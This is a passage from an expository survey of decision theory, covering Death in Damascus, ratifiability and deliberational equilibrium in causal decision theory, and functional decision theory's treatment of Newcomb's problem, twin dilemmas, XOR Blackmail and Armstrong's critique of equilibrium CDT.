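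If Death foresees where the agent will actually go, her coin becomes a bet of this kind. Suppose she is certain that she will toss the coin weighted 50.05 to 49.95. She thinks Death is almost equally likely to be in either city, so each city is worth 499.5. But she is also certain that Death will be wherever the coin sends her. If she is sure that she will toss the coin and sure that she will die, she should be sure that she would die if she tossed it. The coin is therefore worth 0.5005 × 0 + 0.4995 × (−1), or about −0.50. Once she has decided to toss it, she would much rather go straight to either city.

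Plommer shows that no other odds would help. Let the coin select act a with probability p and act b otherwise, and write U(x | y) for the causal value of x once the agent has decided on y. Then:

- U(coin | coin) = p · U(a | a) + (1 − p) · U(b | b)
- U(a | coin) = p · U(a | a) + (1 − p) · U(a | b)

The second value exceeds the first by (1 − p)[U(a | b) − U(b | b)], which is positive whenever b is unratifiable. The same reasoning applies with a and b swapped, so if neither pure act is ratifiable, no mixture of them is ratifiable. The proof assumes that her probability for each state, given the act she ends up performing, is the same whether or not a coin selected the act.

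This assumption fails for a distribution predictor, who knows how likely she is to make each choice but not which one she will make. She then learns nothing about where Death is from how the coin lands. The average is correct, the equilibrium coin is ratifiable, and she has no reason for regret even after it has landed. Plommer accepts all this but thinks, like Levinstein and Soares, that the original story needs a Death whom she cannot evade by tossing a coin.

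Harper's rule therefore works against a distribution predictor but cannot be followed against a Death who foresees the act. Plommer concludes that ratifiability cannot be a requirement of rational choice, because nobody is obliged to do the impossible. He tentatively keeps Joyce's account of what the agent should believe but drops the permission to toss a coin, so she must choose a city outright. He concedes that Arntzenius's official view escapes this objection, which it does only because it covers her beliefs and not her act.

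### Whether indecision is a state to act from

Schwarz raises a similar worry about the equilibrium itself in *Decision problems without equilibria*. In Skyrms's model, the value of the status quo is the average value of the acts the agent is torn between. Schwarz prefers to think of indecision as a state that causes acts, as a decision does, except that the resulting act seems to the agent to be a matter of chance. If Death can foresee the result, being undecided means certain death. But the agent still thinks she would have an even chance of surviving if she were to go to Aleppo outright, or if she were to stay. Both acts then look better to her than remaining undecided, so her indecision is not stable.

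The average still seems to be the right benchmark for revising beliefs. If both acts were better than the status quo, Skyrms's rule would require the agent to raise the total probability of the two acts, which is already one. Schwarz's argument therefore does not undermine the equilibrium beliefs, but it casts doubt on whether an agent who has them can simply let her indecision resolve itself.

A commenter on the post, Dmitri, replies that indecision should not count as an option. If we add it to the table as a third act that leads to death in either state, the only equilibrium gives it probability zero and each city probability one half. But someone evenly divided between the cities is undecided, so the theory would both require and forbid indecision. Schwarz agrees that indecision is not a further option, but maintains that a theory that offers it as the solution still has to take its disadvantages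 into account.

Schwarz is not satisfied with falling back on Arntzenius's view that the theory concerns only beliefs. He wants decision theory to connect an agent's beliefs and desires with her behaviour, well enough to serve as instructions for building an ideal agent. He also points out that an agent's beliefs could themselves put her in danger. Suppose Death is right only 60% of the time, but his sister will kill anyone who finishes deliberating unsure of what she will do. It seems better to settle on one city, with a 40% chance of survival, than to deliberate and end up uncertain. Arntzenius's continuity condition excludes this case, but not one in which the sister's chance of killing the agent rises smoothly with the agent's uncertainty.

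Another of Schwarz's cases tests the rule that one should choose a ratifiable act whenever there is one. The agent can go to Aleppo, Damascus or Homs, and the god Dionysos has probably foreseen which she will choose, even if her choice results from indecision. If he foresaw Aleppo or Damascus, he will wait for her in that city and do something mildly unpleasant to her if she comes. If he foresaw Homs, he will release a gas that kills everyone in the other two cities. A different god will torture her in Homs if she goes there, whatever Dionysos foresaw.

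| | Foreseen: Aleppo | Foreseen: Damascus | Foreseen: Homs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | −1 | 0 | −25 |
| Go to Damascus | 0 | −1 | −25 |
| Go to Homs | −10 | −10 | −20 |

Neither Aleppo nor Damascus is ratifiable, for the usual reason. Homs is, because once she has decided to go there she expects the gas, and −20 is better than −25. If she follows the rule, she therefore goes to Homs to be tortured when she could have accepted a likely loss of 1. Schwarz is unsure what to say. She could defend going to Homs much as a two-boxer defends taking both boxes, since the gas is already in place and it is not her fault that Dionysos expected her to be rational. Dmitri suggests comparing how much good an agent who chooses each act would think it does. An agent who goes to Homs thinks that she has made things 5 better than they would have been elsewhere, while one who goes to Aleppo thinks that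 she has made them 9 better than they would have been in Homs. By that test, she should avoid Homs. The case at least makes it hard to treat ratifiability as an overriding requirement.

### More than one equilibrium

Death in Damascus has a single equilibrium, but a problem in which the forecaster rewards the choice he predicted can have several. Suppose travel is free and the forecaster has left $1,000 in Damascus if he foresaw that the agent would stay, or $2,000 in Aleppo if he foresaw that she would go. If p is her probability of staying, then staying is worth 1,000p and going is worth 2,000(1 − p), so staying is better whenever p is above two thirds. With small enough adjustments, an agent who starts 70% sure of staying becomes certain of it and collects $1,000, while one who starts at 60% ends up in Aleppo with $2,000.

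Arntzenius accepts that if deliberation were a real process, the starting point and the rule for revising beliefs could determine its result. He replies that an ideally rational person is always in equilibrium, so she never has to reach it through deliberation. He adds that she must also be in an equilibrium with at least as much utility as any other. In this example, she would have to be certain of going to Aleppo.

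Nothing in CDT seems to support this condition. The forecaster has already left the money, so an agent who is certain that she will stay in Damascus and that the money is there would gain nothing by going to Aleppo. She fails the condition because a different set of beliefs would have contained better news about what the forecaster did, and this is close to the reasoning that causal theorists reject in Newcomb's problem. Without the condition, though, equilibrium CDT must allow that two agents with the same payoffs and the same predictor may rationally do opposite things because they began with different guesses about themselves.

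### Comparison with Nash equilibrium

In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, possibly mixed, such that no player would gain by changing only her own choice. Arntzenius, drawing on Skyrms, describes conditions under which deliberation leads to a Nash equilibrium. Each player treats the other players' acts as states of the world. The players start with the same probabilities for everyone's acts, regard those acts as independent of one another, and know each other's rules for revising beliefs. Under these conditions, the deliberational equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria.

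Death in Damascus breaks the condition of independence, because the agent takes her act to be evidence of Death's. The effect shows up when travel costs $1. Consider first a Death who plays to catch her. He cannot foresee her choice, and he cares only about whether he finds her, not about where. Each player's odds then have to leave the other indifferent:

- If she were likelier to be in one city, Death would go there for certain, and she would want to be in the other. So she must flee with probability 0.5.
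- If Death goes to Aleppo with probability d, staying is worth 1,000d to her and fleeing 999 − 1,000d. These are equal when d = 0.4995.

The fare changes Death's odds but not hers, even though she is the one who pays it. Her odds depend on what would make Death indifferent, and he does not care about the fare.

A Death who matches her has no preferences to satisfy, and the probability that he is in Aleppo equals the probability that she flees. She is still indifferent only when the probability that he is in Aleppo is 0.4995, so the probability that she flees must also be 0.4995.

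| | Probability that she flees | Probability that Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Death plays to catch her | 0.5 | 0.4995 |
| Death matches her | 0.4995 | 0.4995 |

If she fled with probability 0.4995 against the first Death, she would be slightly more likely to be in Damascus, and he would go there every time. Khan describes the mixture that deliberative CDT recommends as the Nash equilibrium of a game between the traveller and Death. For a Death who simply wants to catch her, this description is correct only when travel is free.

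Ratifiability also applies to learning by trial and error. Bell, Linsefors, Oesterheld and Skalse (2021) studied value-based learners, programs that estimate from experience how much reward each action brings and come to favour the action with the highest estimate. The environment responds to the learner's policy, meaning the odds with which it selects each action. They proved that such a learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy, though the theorem does not guarantee that it will converge. Once the odds stop changing, the environment's response stops changing too, and the estimates come to reflect what each action earns against that response. The learner then drops any action that earns less than another. If it settles in a Damascus problem where Death matches its odds, it must flee 49.95% of the time. In Newcomb's problem it cannot settle on one-boxing, because taking both boxes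 earns $1,000 more whatever the odds that box B is full.

### Whether deliberation can reconcile the two theories

An evidential agent who holds the predictor's reliability fixed almost always ends her deliberation by one-boxing. Huttegger considers an agent who does not hold it fixed, building on the philosopher Ellery Eells's defence of EDT. Eells argued that if the forecast and the choice have a common cause in the agent's mind, that cause can influence a rational agent's choice only through her beliefs and desires. Once she knows these beliefs and desires, she learns nothing more about box B from her act. Philosophers call this knowledge a metatickle, after an imagined tickle in the finger that would reveal whether the money was there.

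Skyrms objected that deliberation need not make the agent certain of one-boxing. In his model, the evidential link between act and forecast fades as the agent becomes certain of either act. When she is nearly certain of one-boxing, the link is so weak that two-boxing starts to look better. That makes her less certain, which restores the link. Her deliberation may settle with her almost, but never entirely, sure that she will take one box. Huttegger replies that she has no reason to stop there, since her act still carries unused information about the box.

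In his own model, the link fades as she deliberates, whatever she is currently inclined to do. P(full | one-box) and P(full | two-box) move towards each other while she moves towards the act with the higher evidential value. With the usual payoffs, one-boxing has the higher evidential value only while P(full | one-box) exceeds P(full | two-box) by more than 0.001, the ratio of the thousand to the million. If the gap keeps closing, it eventually falls below 0.001. She then turns towards two-boxing and ends up certain of it, even if she was moving towards one-boxing at first.

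Huttegger allows that the gap may stay open if the agent believes that the predictor knows something about how she makes decisions that she cannot discover by reflection. He says that such an agent does not see herself as acting with integrity, that is, as choosing purely on the basis of her beliefs, utilities and a decision rule she endorses. This is a substantial restriction, because the gap remains open for any agent who still believes at the end of deliberation that the predictor would be right 99% of the time whichever act she performed, and under EDT she should still take one box.

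Khan applies the same model to Death in Damascus and finds that the reconciliation fails. Let s be the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that the agent stays, and f the probability that he is there given that she flees. With the dollar payoffs, the evidential value of staying is 1,000s and that of fleeing is 999 − 1,000f, so the two are equal when s + f = 0.999. The comparison therefore depends on the sum of the two conditional probabilities, whereas in Newcomb's problem it depends on their difference.

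Khan thinks it most plausible that the two probabilities approach each other by equal steps, since both reflect Death's reliability and there is no reason to trust one more than the other. Their difference shrinks but their sum stays the same, so whichever act was better at the start remains better, and deliberation only makes the agent certain of it. If Death is equally reliable about both cities, the sum is 1 and she stays. If he catches 99% of those who stay and 98% of those who flee, the sum is 0.99 and she flees. Both results differ from the causal agent's equilibrium, in which she is 49.95% confident that she will flee.

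Agreement is possible only in special circumstances. The evidential agent could begin with conditional probabilities that sum to exactly 0.999 and with the right confidence that she will flee, so that deliberation doesn't change what she expects to do. Otherwise the probabilities would have to follow a less direct path, at exactly the speed that brings her to the right point as the link disappears. Khan calls such a reconciliation forced. The ordinary result is also strange, because an agent who faces an equally reliable Death ends up certain that she will stay in Damascus while thinking it only 50% likely that he is there.

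## Functional decision theory: choosing the output of one's own procedure

Functional decision theory (FDT) changes CDT's formula, whereas equilibrium theorists keep the formula and change the beliefs the agent puts into it. An FDT agent evaluates the possible outputs of her decision procedure instead of her acts. FDT's proponents think a CDT agent errs by imagining that she acts differently while the forecast stays the same, even though she believes the forecaster is nearly always right. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) sets out the theory at length, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares) defends it more briefly.

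### The twin prisoner's dilemma

An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must either cooperate or defect. They cannot communicate, but each knows that the other reasons exactly as she does. Yudkowsky and Soares give the agent these payoffs:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The figures are the same as in Newcomb's problem, and David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure. A CDT agent defects, because she cannot affect her twin's choice and defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so each gets $1,000. An EDT agent cooperates, because her cooperating would be evidence that her twin is cooperating too.

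An FDT agent also cooperates, but for a different reason. She notices that her twin is following the same reasoning, so they must reach the same conclusion. Each gets $1,000 if they both defect and $1,000,000 if they both cooperate, so she cooperates. She does this purely for her own gain, and she would defect against a player who decided by tossing a coin.

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to a group of ten agents. Each can spend $1,000 to reach a voting booth, and each receives $1,000,000 if all ten vote. FDT agents who know that they all reason alike will vote. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that ten CDT agents would stay at home unless they were already convinced that the others would vote. This overstates the difficulty for CDT, because a CDT agent should vote if she thinks there is more than a 0.1% chance that all nine others will. If she regards their choices as independent,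 it is enough that she thinks each of them is 47% likely to vote. CDT still has a problem because the group has more than one equilibrium. Optimistic CDT agents all vote and pessimistic ones all stay at home, whereas FDT agents vote whatever they expected at the start.

### Subjunctive dependence

The twins' choices match, although neither choice causes the other. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the match by subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both depends subjunctively on that function, so if its output were different, both would behave differently.

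They compare the twins to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each adding 6,288 and 1,048. No signal passes between the calculators, but someone who sees 7,336 on one can be fairly sure the other shows it too. The calculators may have different designs and need not even share a history, since humans and aliens could each have discovered arithmetic and built a calculator.

Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. A scribe in Paris who copies down whatever a calculator displays would have written something different if the display had been different. Correlation alone does not imply subjunctive dependence. Suppose the scribe's calculator and one in Tokyo are both pink by coincidence. If she had bought a green one instead, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

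Yudkowsky and Soares assume that a predictor works from some representation of the agent, such as a mental model, notes on paper or a computer simulation. In effect, the agent has a twin inside the predictor's mind, even though the predictor herself need not make decisions the way the agent does. An imperfect representation weakens the dependence between prediction and decision but does not remove it, just as one calculator's answer remains good evidence about another's even though either might occasionally malfunction.

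Neal (2026) uses the idea of an inner twin differently, arguing in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that nearly perfect prediction would require the predictor to simulate the agent's thoughts. If such a simulation would be conscious, the agent cannot tell whether she is the real participant or the simulated one, whose choice determines what goes into box B. Neal concludes that even a CDT agent should then take one box. FDT does not rely on this doubt, because an FDT agent can be certain that she is the real participant and still regard the forecast as dependent on her procedure.

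Levinstein and Soares extend the notion to forecasters who know nothing about how the agent thinks. Death may look up her name in an appointment book, for example. If the book is reliable, they argue, it lists Damascus because her procedure outputs "stay", even if someone wrote the entry before she was born. This stretches the original definition, since an appointment book does not compute anything. The extension is easier to accept if whoever compiled the book had worked out what she would do.

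### Intervening on the procedure

Levinstein and Soares state the theory in a formula much like CDT's:

U(a) = Σₛ P(s | do(FDT(P, G) = a)) · u(a, s)

FDT(P, G) stands for the output of the agent's decision procedure when its inputs are P, her degrees of belief, and G, a graph of what she thinks depends on what. A CDT agent asks how likely each state would be if she performed act a, whereas an FDT agent asks how likely it would be if her procedure had output a. Each of the FDT agent's dependency hypotheses therefore specifies how the world would depend on each possible output of her procedure, which covers more than the physical effects of her acts.

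The graph has a node for each relevant variable and arrows showing which variables depend on which. An intervention on a node changes only the variables that can be reached by following the arrows out of it. The two theories give her different graphs for Newcomb's problem:

- For CDT: predisposition → act; predisposition → prediction → box B; act and box B → payoff.
- For FDT: output of the procedure → act; output of the procedure → prediction → box B; act and box B → payoff.

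A CDT agent intervenes on her act. The only arrow out of that node goes to the payoff, so her beliefs about box B stay the same. An FDT agent intervenes on the output of her decision procedure, which has one path to the payoff through her act and another through the prediction and box B. The second path doesn't imply that she influences the past. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an FDT agent who understands physics will deny that any signal travels from her choice back to the prediction. The output node represents the value of a certain function for certain inputs, which is a mathematical fact and doesn't occur at any particular time.

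Levinstein and Soares sum this up in a slogan: "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." The agent already has a procedure, and the question is what it should conclude. They explain in a note that she does not choose which algorithm to have, as the slogan could suggest. The theory still recommends a particular act.

The definition is circular in one respect, because the graph that goes into the procedure contains a node for the procedure's own output. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as harmless, since the agent can include the node without knowing its value, and a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to build structures that accurately describe themselves. They worry more about counterlogicals, which are statements about what would be true if some mathematical or logical truth were false. The agent needs counterlogicals to compare possible outputs, because her function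 can have only one output for a given input.

All three theories assign an act the same value when it correlates with other events only because it causes them, as in everyday decisions. They diverge when the act also correlates with something it does not cause, such as a predictor's forecast or a twin's choice.

### Forerunners and artificial agents

Functional decision theory grew out of discussions among people interested in artificial agents. In August 2009, Wei Dai posted *Towards a New Decision Theory* on the forum LessWrong. He asked readers to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI with access to its own source code and a record of everything it has observed. His proposal became known as updateless decision theory. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* explains that an updateless agent chooses the policy (a mapping from observations to actions) that looks best given its prior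 beliefs.

*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) extended causal networks to represent the decision-maker as a computation whose result may also appear elsewhere. The theory recommends taking one box and cooperating in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their article at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the safety of advanced AI. MIRI's post announcing the Damascus article, *New paper*, presents FDT as a successor to timeless decision theory, which "made the mistake of conditioning on observations", and as a generalisation of Dai's theory with fewer philosophical commitments.

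Levinstein and Soares also credit the philosophers Wolfgang Spohn, Christopher Meacham and David Gauthier with related ideas. Spohn defended an unusual version of CDT that recommends one-boxing. Neal reports that, for Spohn, the agent has in effect decided before the predictor acts, even if she has never thought about the question, because thinking about it only reveals a view she already held. Neal objects that people can reconsider and reach a different conclusion. FDT seems to avoid this objection, because the forecast depends on the conclusion the agent's deliberation will reach, which she need not have held beforehand.

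In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) wanted to describe an ideal decision procedure that artificial systems could approximate, as part of aligning such systems with human interests. They argued that the standard formulations of decision theory could not provide one. Yudkowsky and Soares add that programs are easier to copy than brains and often easier to predict. A program can meet an exact copy of itself, whereas a psychological twin is far-fetched for a human. Programmers may also put a system into predictor problems unintentionally, by basing their own behaviour on forecasts of what it will do.

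### Newcomb's problem

Suppose again that the predictor is right 99% of the time. When an FDT agent sets her output to "one-box" in the graph, her act changes and the predictor has probably foreseen it, so she puts the probability that box B is full at 0.99. When she sets it to "two-box", the probability falls to 0.01. One-boxing is therefore worth 990,000 to her and two-boxing 11,000, the same values as under EDT, and she takes one box. If the predictor has accuracy r for both choices, the two options are worth the same when

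1,000,000r = 1,000,000(1 − r) + 1,000

which gives r = 0.5005. Above 50.05%, she should take one box. EDT has the same break-even point, but FDT adds a condition. The predictor's accuracy has to come from forecasting the output of the agent's procedure. Any accuracy that comes from elsewhere doesn't count in favour of one-boxing.

An FDT agent who has done this calculation will be almost certain that she will take only box B, and therefore 99% sure that it is full. An obvious objection is that she should then take the other box too. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that she must evaluate this option like any other, by supposing that her procedure outputs it. If her procedure output "two-box", the predictor would probably have left box B empty, so two-boxing is still worth only $11,000, however confident she is that she won't do it.

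EDT lacks this protection in the extreme case where an agent is already certain whether she will take one box or two. She cannot calculate the value of the other option, because the conditional probability would require dividing by zero. Her decision then follows her prior certainty instead of the predictor's reliability. An agent who uses interventions can evaluate an option even if she gives it zero prior probability.

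Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the argument that one-boxing is dominated. That argument changes the agent's act while holding the forecast fixed. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3,159 for 6,288 + 1,048, although the sum is still 7,336. If we instead hold fixed the *relation* between forecast and choice, switching from one box to two makes the agent poorer. They conclude that each theory has its own notion of dominance, so the causal notion cannot be an independent argument for CDT. The same reasoning rules out using FDT's notion as an independent argument for FDT.

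### Death in Damascus

In Death in Damascus, arrows run from the output of the agent's procedure to both her act and Death's location. If she sets the output to "stay", Death is in Damascus and she dies there, for a value of 0. If she sets it to "flee", Death is in Aleppo and she dies there after paying the fare, for a value of −1. She stays because that output has the higher value.

These figures match what she expects to happen. The equilibrium CDT agent also expects to die, yet she values each city at 499.5.

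The verdict does not require a perfect Death. Suppose he forecasts correctly with probability p, whichever city the agent chooses:

- staying: p × 0 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = 1,000(1 − p)
- fleeing: p × (−1) + (1 − p) × 999 = 1,000(1 − p) − 1

| Death's accuracy | Value of staying | Value of fleeing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | −1 |
| 99% | 10 | 9 |
| 90% | 100 | 99 |
| 50% | 500 | 499 |

Death's accuracy affects her chance of survival but not how the cities compare. Staying is always better by the price of the trip, much as a CDT agent always sees taking both boxes as better by $1,000.

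FDT sometimes recommends fleeing. If Death foresees 99% of decisions to stay but only 98% of decisions to flee, staying is worth 10 and fleeing 19, so an FDT agent flees. The trip is worth the dollar as long as choosing it lowers her chance of death by more than 0.1 percentage points. She will not pay for a trip that doesn't change her chance of death. She also will not decide by tossing a coin if a perfect Death can foresee how it lands, since the toss would only add a chance of paying the fare.

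Yudkowsky and Soares use larger amounts in their version, where a life is worth $1,000,000 and the journey costs $1,000. The equilibrium beliefs are again 50.05% and 49.95%. An agent who acted on those odds would flee 49.95% of the time and waste $499.50 on average. An FDT agent regards the $1,000,000 as lost, so it stays and keeps the $1,000.

### Correlations that an FDT agent ignores

EDT and FDT have agreed so far, but XOR Blackmail separates them. Soares and Fallenstein devised the problem, whose name refers to the logical operation "exclusive or". An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and also forecasts how the agent would respond to a certain letter. The predictor sends the letter if exactly one of these statements is true:

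- The house has no termites, and the agent will pay the predictor $1,000 on receiving the letter.
- The house has termites, and the agent will not pay.

The letter itself explains this rule. The agent receives it and has to decide whether to pay.

An EDT agent pays because, given that she has the letter, paying implies that the house is free of termites and she loses $1,000, while refusing implies that it is infested and she loses $1,000,000. Eells's defence of EDT, which relies on the agent's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires, does not help here. The letter is true whatever her motives, so her response is always evidence about the termites. Yudkowsky and Soares note that she pays even if she already knows that she will.

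An FDT agent considers what her output affects. Her response to the letter influences whether the predictor sends it but not whether the house has termites. Let t be the probability of termites before any letter arrives. MIRI's *New paper*, a post announcing Yudkowsky and Soares's article, goes through the four possibilities:

| Response to the letter | House has termites | House has no termites |
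|---|---|---|
| Pay | No letter; she loses $1,000,000 | Letter; she loses $1,000 |
| Refuse | Letter; she loses $1,000,000 | No letter; she loses nothing |

The expected values are therefore:

- paying: −1,000,000t − 1,000(1 − t)
- refusing: −1,000,000t

Refusing is better by $1,000(1 − t), where t is the chance of termites. If that chance is 1%, the expected value of paying is −$10,990 and that of refusing is −$10,000. Levinstein and Soares also rank refusing higher, but by a flat $1,000, because their calculation also subtracts the payment when the house is infested and no letter comes.

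Suppose the predictor does this to many people. Termites are just as common among people who would pay as among people who would refuse. A person's willingness to pay only determines whether she gets the letter when her house is sound or when it is infested. As a result, everyone who gets a letter and pays has a sound house, while everyone who gets one and refuses has termites. This correlation tempts the EDT agent to pay because it makes paying look like excellent protection.

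CDT also recommends refusing, but for a different reason. A CDT agent who has refused believes that if she had paid, she would still have had the letter and the termites and would have lost another $1,000. In that scenario, an infallible predictor has sent a false letter. An FDT agent believes that the letter would never have come if she had paid.

This answer reflects a second difference from CDT, in how the agent uses observations. A CDT agent who sees the letter adds this to her beliefs and then compares her acts. An FDT agent instead changes where she intervenes. She sets what her procedure outputs when given the letter as input, and this affects whether the letter arrives at all.

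Soares and Fallenstein describe another blackmail problem. A blackmailer has a program that will publish damaging secrets, costing the agent $1,000,000, unless the agent sends $1,000 within a day. Publication would hurt the blackmailer too, so she runs the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Once it is running, CDT and EDT agents both pay, which makes them attractive targets. An FDT agent refuses, because a procedure that outputs "refuse" keeps the blackmailer from running the program.

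She also refuses if the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose the blackmailer runs the program against 0.09% of the people who would refuse. On average, an agent who would refuse loses $900, while one who pays loses $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an FDT agent should refuse even when the program is already running and refusal will cost her the million. For a similar reason, she would leave the $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem even if both boxes were transparent and she could see the million. These verdicts are much harder to accept than her refusal in XOR Blackmail, where paying cannot improve her situation.

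FDT gives a different result when the predictor does not model the agent. Levinstein and Soares imagine a Newcomb predictor who looks only at eye colour, in a world where 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this also takes both boxes. Her procedure does not affect her eye colour, so the graph has no arrow from the procedure's output to the prediction. Box B is empty whatever she does, so she gains $1,000 by taking both.

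An EDT agent who knew that she had blue eyes would also take both boxes, because her act would give her no further evidence about the prediction. The two theories disagree if she has never seen her own eyes. Suppose half the population has blue eyes and half brown, 99% of brown-eyed people take one box, and she considers herself typical. Her choice is then strong evidence of her eye colour. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth 990,000 and two-boxing 11,000, so she takes one box. Under FDT, the chance that box B is full is 50% whatever she does, so one-boxing is worth 500,000 and two-boxing 501,000. An FDT agent therefore needs to know why the predictor is usually right as well as how often. She can't learn why from the predictor's record alone, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe working out such dependencies from evidence as perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

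### Stable advice from a single rule

FDT's proponents mainly claim that one rule gives what they regard as the right answer in problems where its rivals fail. A CDT agent misses out on the million in Newcomb's problem, and an EDT agent pays the blackmailer in XOR Blackmail. An agent could do well in both by switching between the two theories, but she would need a principle for when to switch. FDT supplies the principle that she should count a correlation only if the other event depends on the output of her decision procedure. Levinstein and Soares add a case, Death on Olympus, in which FDT recommends an act that is dominated under CDT but leaves the agent better off.

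Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that FDT's advice is stable. In Death in Damascus, the values that an FDT agent gives the two cities do not depend on what she expects to do, so deciding to stay gives her no reason to reconsider. They emphasise that she doesn't need a ratifiability test or a way of binding herself in advance, and that she never pays for a journey that cannot save her.

These advantages depend on the arrow from the agent's procedure to the forecast. Without it, intervening on her procedure would leave her opinion about Death's location unchanged, just as intervening on her act does. FDT would then assign staying and fleeing the same values as CDT. Its advice would be just as unstable, because her opinion would still vary with what she expected to do.

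## Whether the equilibrium account uses only part of what it knows about the predictor

An agent who follows equilibrium CDT treats her own inclinations as evidence of where Death is, but her graph has no arrow from her own procedure to his forecast. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought that a theory that uses this evidence has no good reason to leave out the arrow. In *Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step* (2017), he argues that equilibrium CDT, which he calls "eCDT", is a partial version of FDT.

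### Two orders of calculation

Let x be the chance that the agent flees and y the chance that Death is in Aleppo. Her life is worth V to her and the journey costs c. She survives if she flees while Death is in Damascus, or stays while he is in Aleppo. If the two choices are independent once we know x and y, her expected utility is

W(x, y) = V[x(1 − y) + (1 − x)y] − cx

Death's odds match hers, so y must equal x. The result depends on when we impose this condition.

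In equilibrium CDT, as Armstrong presents it, the agent first calculates how W changes with x while y stays fixed. The rate of change is V(1 − 2y) − c, which is zero when y = 1/2 − c/(2V). The agent sets x equal to y only after this step. With a life worth $1,000 and a $1 fare, the chance of fleeing is 999/2000, or 49.95%.

The other order is to set y equal to x at the start. The formula becomes

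W(x, x) = 2Vx(1 − x) − cx

and its rate of change is 2V(1 − 2x) − c. This is zero when x = 1/2 − c/(4V), or 1999/4000 in the original case. The first solution is worth (V − c)/2, and the second is worth c²/(8V) more.

| Fare, for a life worth $1,000 | Chance of fleeing if y is fixed first | Value | Chance of fleeing if y = x first | Value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 49.95% | 499.5 | 49.975% | 499.500125 | $0.000125 |
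| $400 | 30% | 300 | 40% | 320 | $20 |

With the $1 fare, the gain is only about an eightieth of a cent, so the difference is easier to see with the $400 fare. An agent who flees 30% of the time survives 42% of the time and pays $120 on average. If she flees 40% of the time, she survives 48% of the time and pays $160 on average. The extra six percentage points of survival are worth $60 and cost her $40.

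The better solution has her making the expensive journey more often because Death's odds move with hers. At the 30% solution, a small increase in x would make no difference to her if his odds stayed fixed. But the increase also makes him more likely to be in Aleppo, which benefits her because she usually stays in Damascus.

In *[Error]: Statistical Death in Damascus*, Armstrong set the two probabilities equal before differentiating, so he mistakenly attributed 1999/4000 to equilibrium CDT. He concluded that equilibrium CDT and FDT agree about a Death who knows only the agent's odds. He later marked the post as mistaken and explained that he should have differentiated first. With the correction, the two theories disagree even about that weaker Death.

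### Taking the odds as given or setting them first

Game theorists distinguish a player who takes the other side's strategy as given from a Stackelberg leader, who commits to a strategy first, knowing that the other side will respond to it. The equilibrium agent calculates like the first player, and an agent who sets y equal to x at the start calculates like a Stackelberg leader.

Suppose the agent really could move first, fixing her odds before Death tosses a coin with the same odds to decide where to go. Her choice now causes his odds, so under ordinary CDT she should flee with a 40% chance when the fare is $400. A causal agent should be willing to pay up to $20 to commit before Death makes his forecast.

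In the actual story, Death moves first. If there is a 40% chance that he is in Aleppo, staying is worth 400 to the agent, and tossing a coin with a 40% chance of fleeing is worth only 320. A causal agent would therefore stay without tossing the coin, and if Death had foreseen this, he would not have given Aleppo a 40% chance. An FDT agent tosses the coin because she thinks Death's odds depend on what her procedure outputs, regardless of who moved first.

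A causal theorist can describe the extra $20 as a reward for being a certain type of person, which the agent cannot get by choosing well now. Schwarz makes a similar point about the twin prisoner's dilemma in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In his version, two rational prisoners serve five years each, while two irrational prisoners who kept quiet would serve only one.

Committing first also has an awkward consequence when the fare is more than the agent's life is worth to her. Suppose it is $1,200. Surviving in Aleppo is then worth −200 and dying in Damascus is worth 0, so fleeing is dominated, and a causal agent stays and dies. But setting y equal to x at the start still gives a 20% chance of fleeing. The agent then survives 32% of the time and pays $240 on average, for an average value of 80, compared with 0 for the causal agent. (The formula for the gain, c²/(8V), doesn't apply here,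 because the equilibrium agent never flees.) But the policy works only if she goes through with fleeing when her coin lands that way, one time in five, and she would regret the journey even if it saved her life.

### Two predictors with the same odds

These calculations assume a distribution predictor, who knows only the agent's odds. Armstrong calls him Statistical Death in the first post and Average Death in the second. The original Death foresees the choice. If the agent flees 30% of the time, either predictor is in Aleppo 30% of the time, but the combinations are very different:

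| | Distribution predictor | Perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Both in Aleppo; she dies | 9% | 30% |
| Both in Damascus; she dies | 49% | 70% |
| She is in Aleppo, Death in Damascus | 21% | 0% |
| She is in Damascus, Death in Aleppo | 21% | 0% |

Armstrong says in his first post that equilibrium CDT can reason only about cases like the first column, where multiplying the agent's probability of each choice by Death's gives the probability of each combination. FDT can reason about both columns. Against a perfect predictor, the agent never survives and only the fare varies, so her true expected utility is −cx, where c is the fare and x is her probability of fleeing. This is highest when x is zero, so an FDT agent stays. In the original case, an agent who flees with probability 999/2000 values her situation at 499.5, but agents like her lose about 50 cents on average.

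This part of the criticism does not depend on which order of calculation we prefer. Imagine a Death who foresees the agent's actual city with probability q and otherwise knows only her odds. Her average result is then 2V(1 − q)x(1 − x) − cx. With a life worth $1,000 and the $400 fare:

| Chance q that Death foresees the city | Best chance of fleeing | Average result at the best odds | Average result at the equilibrium odds of 30% |
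|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 320 | 300 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 90 | 90 |
| 0.8 | 0% | 0 | −36 |
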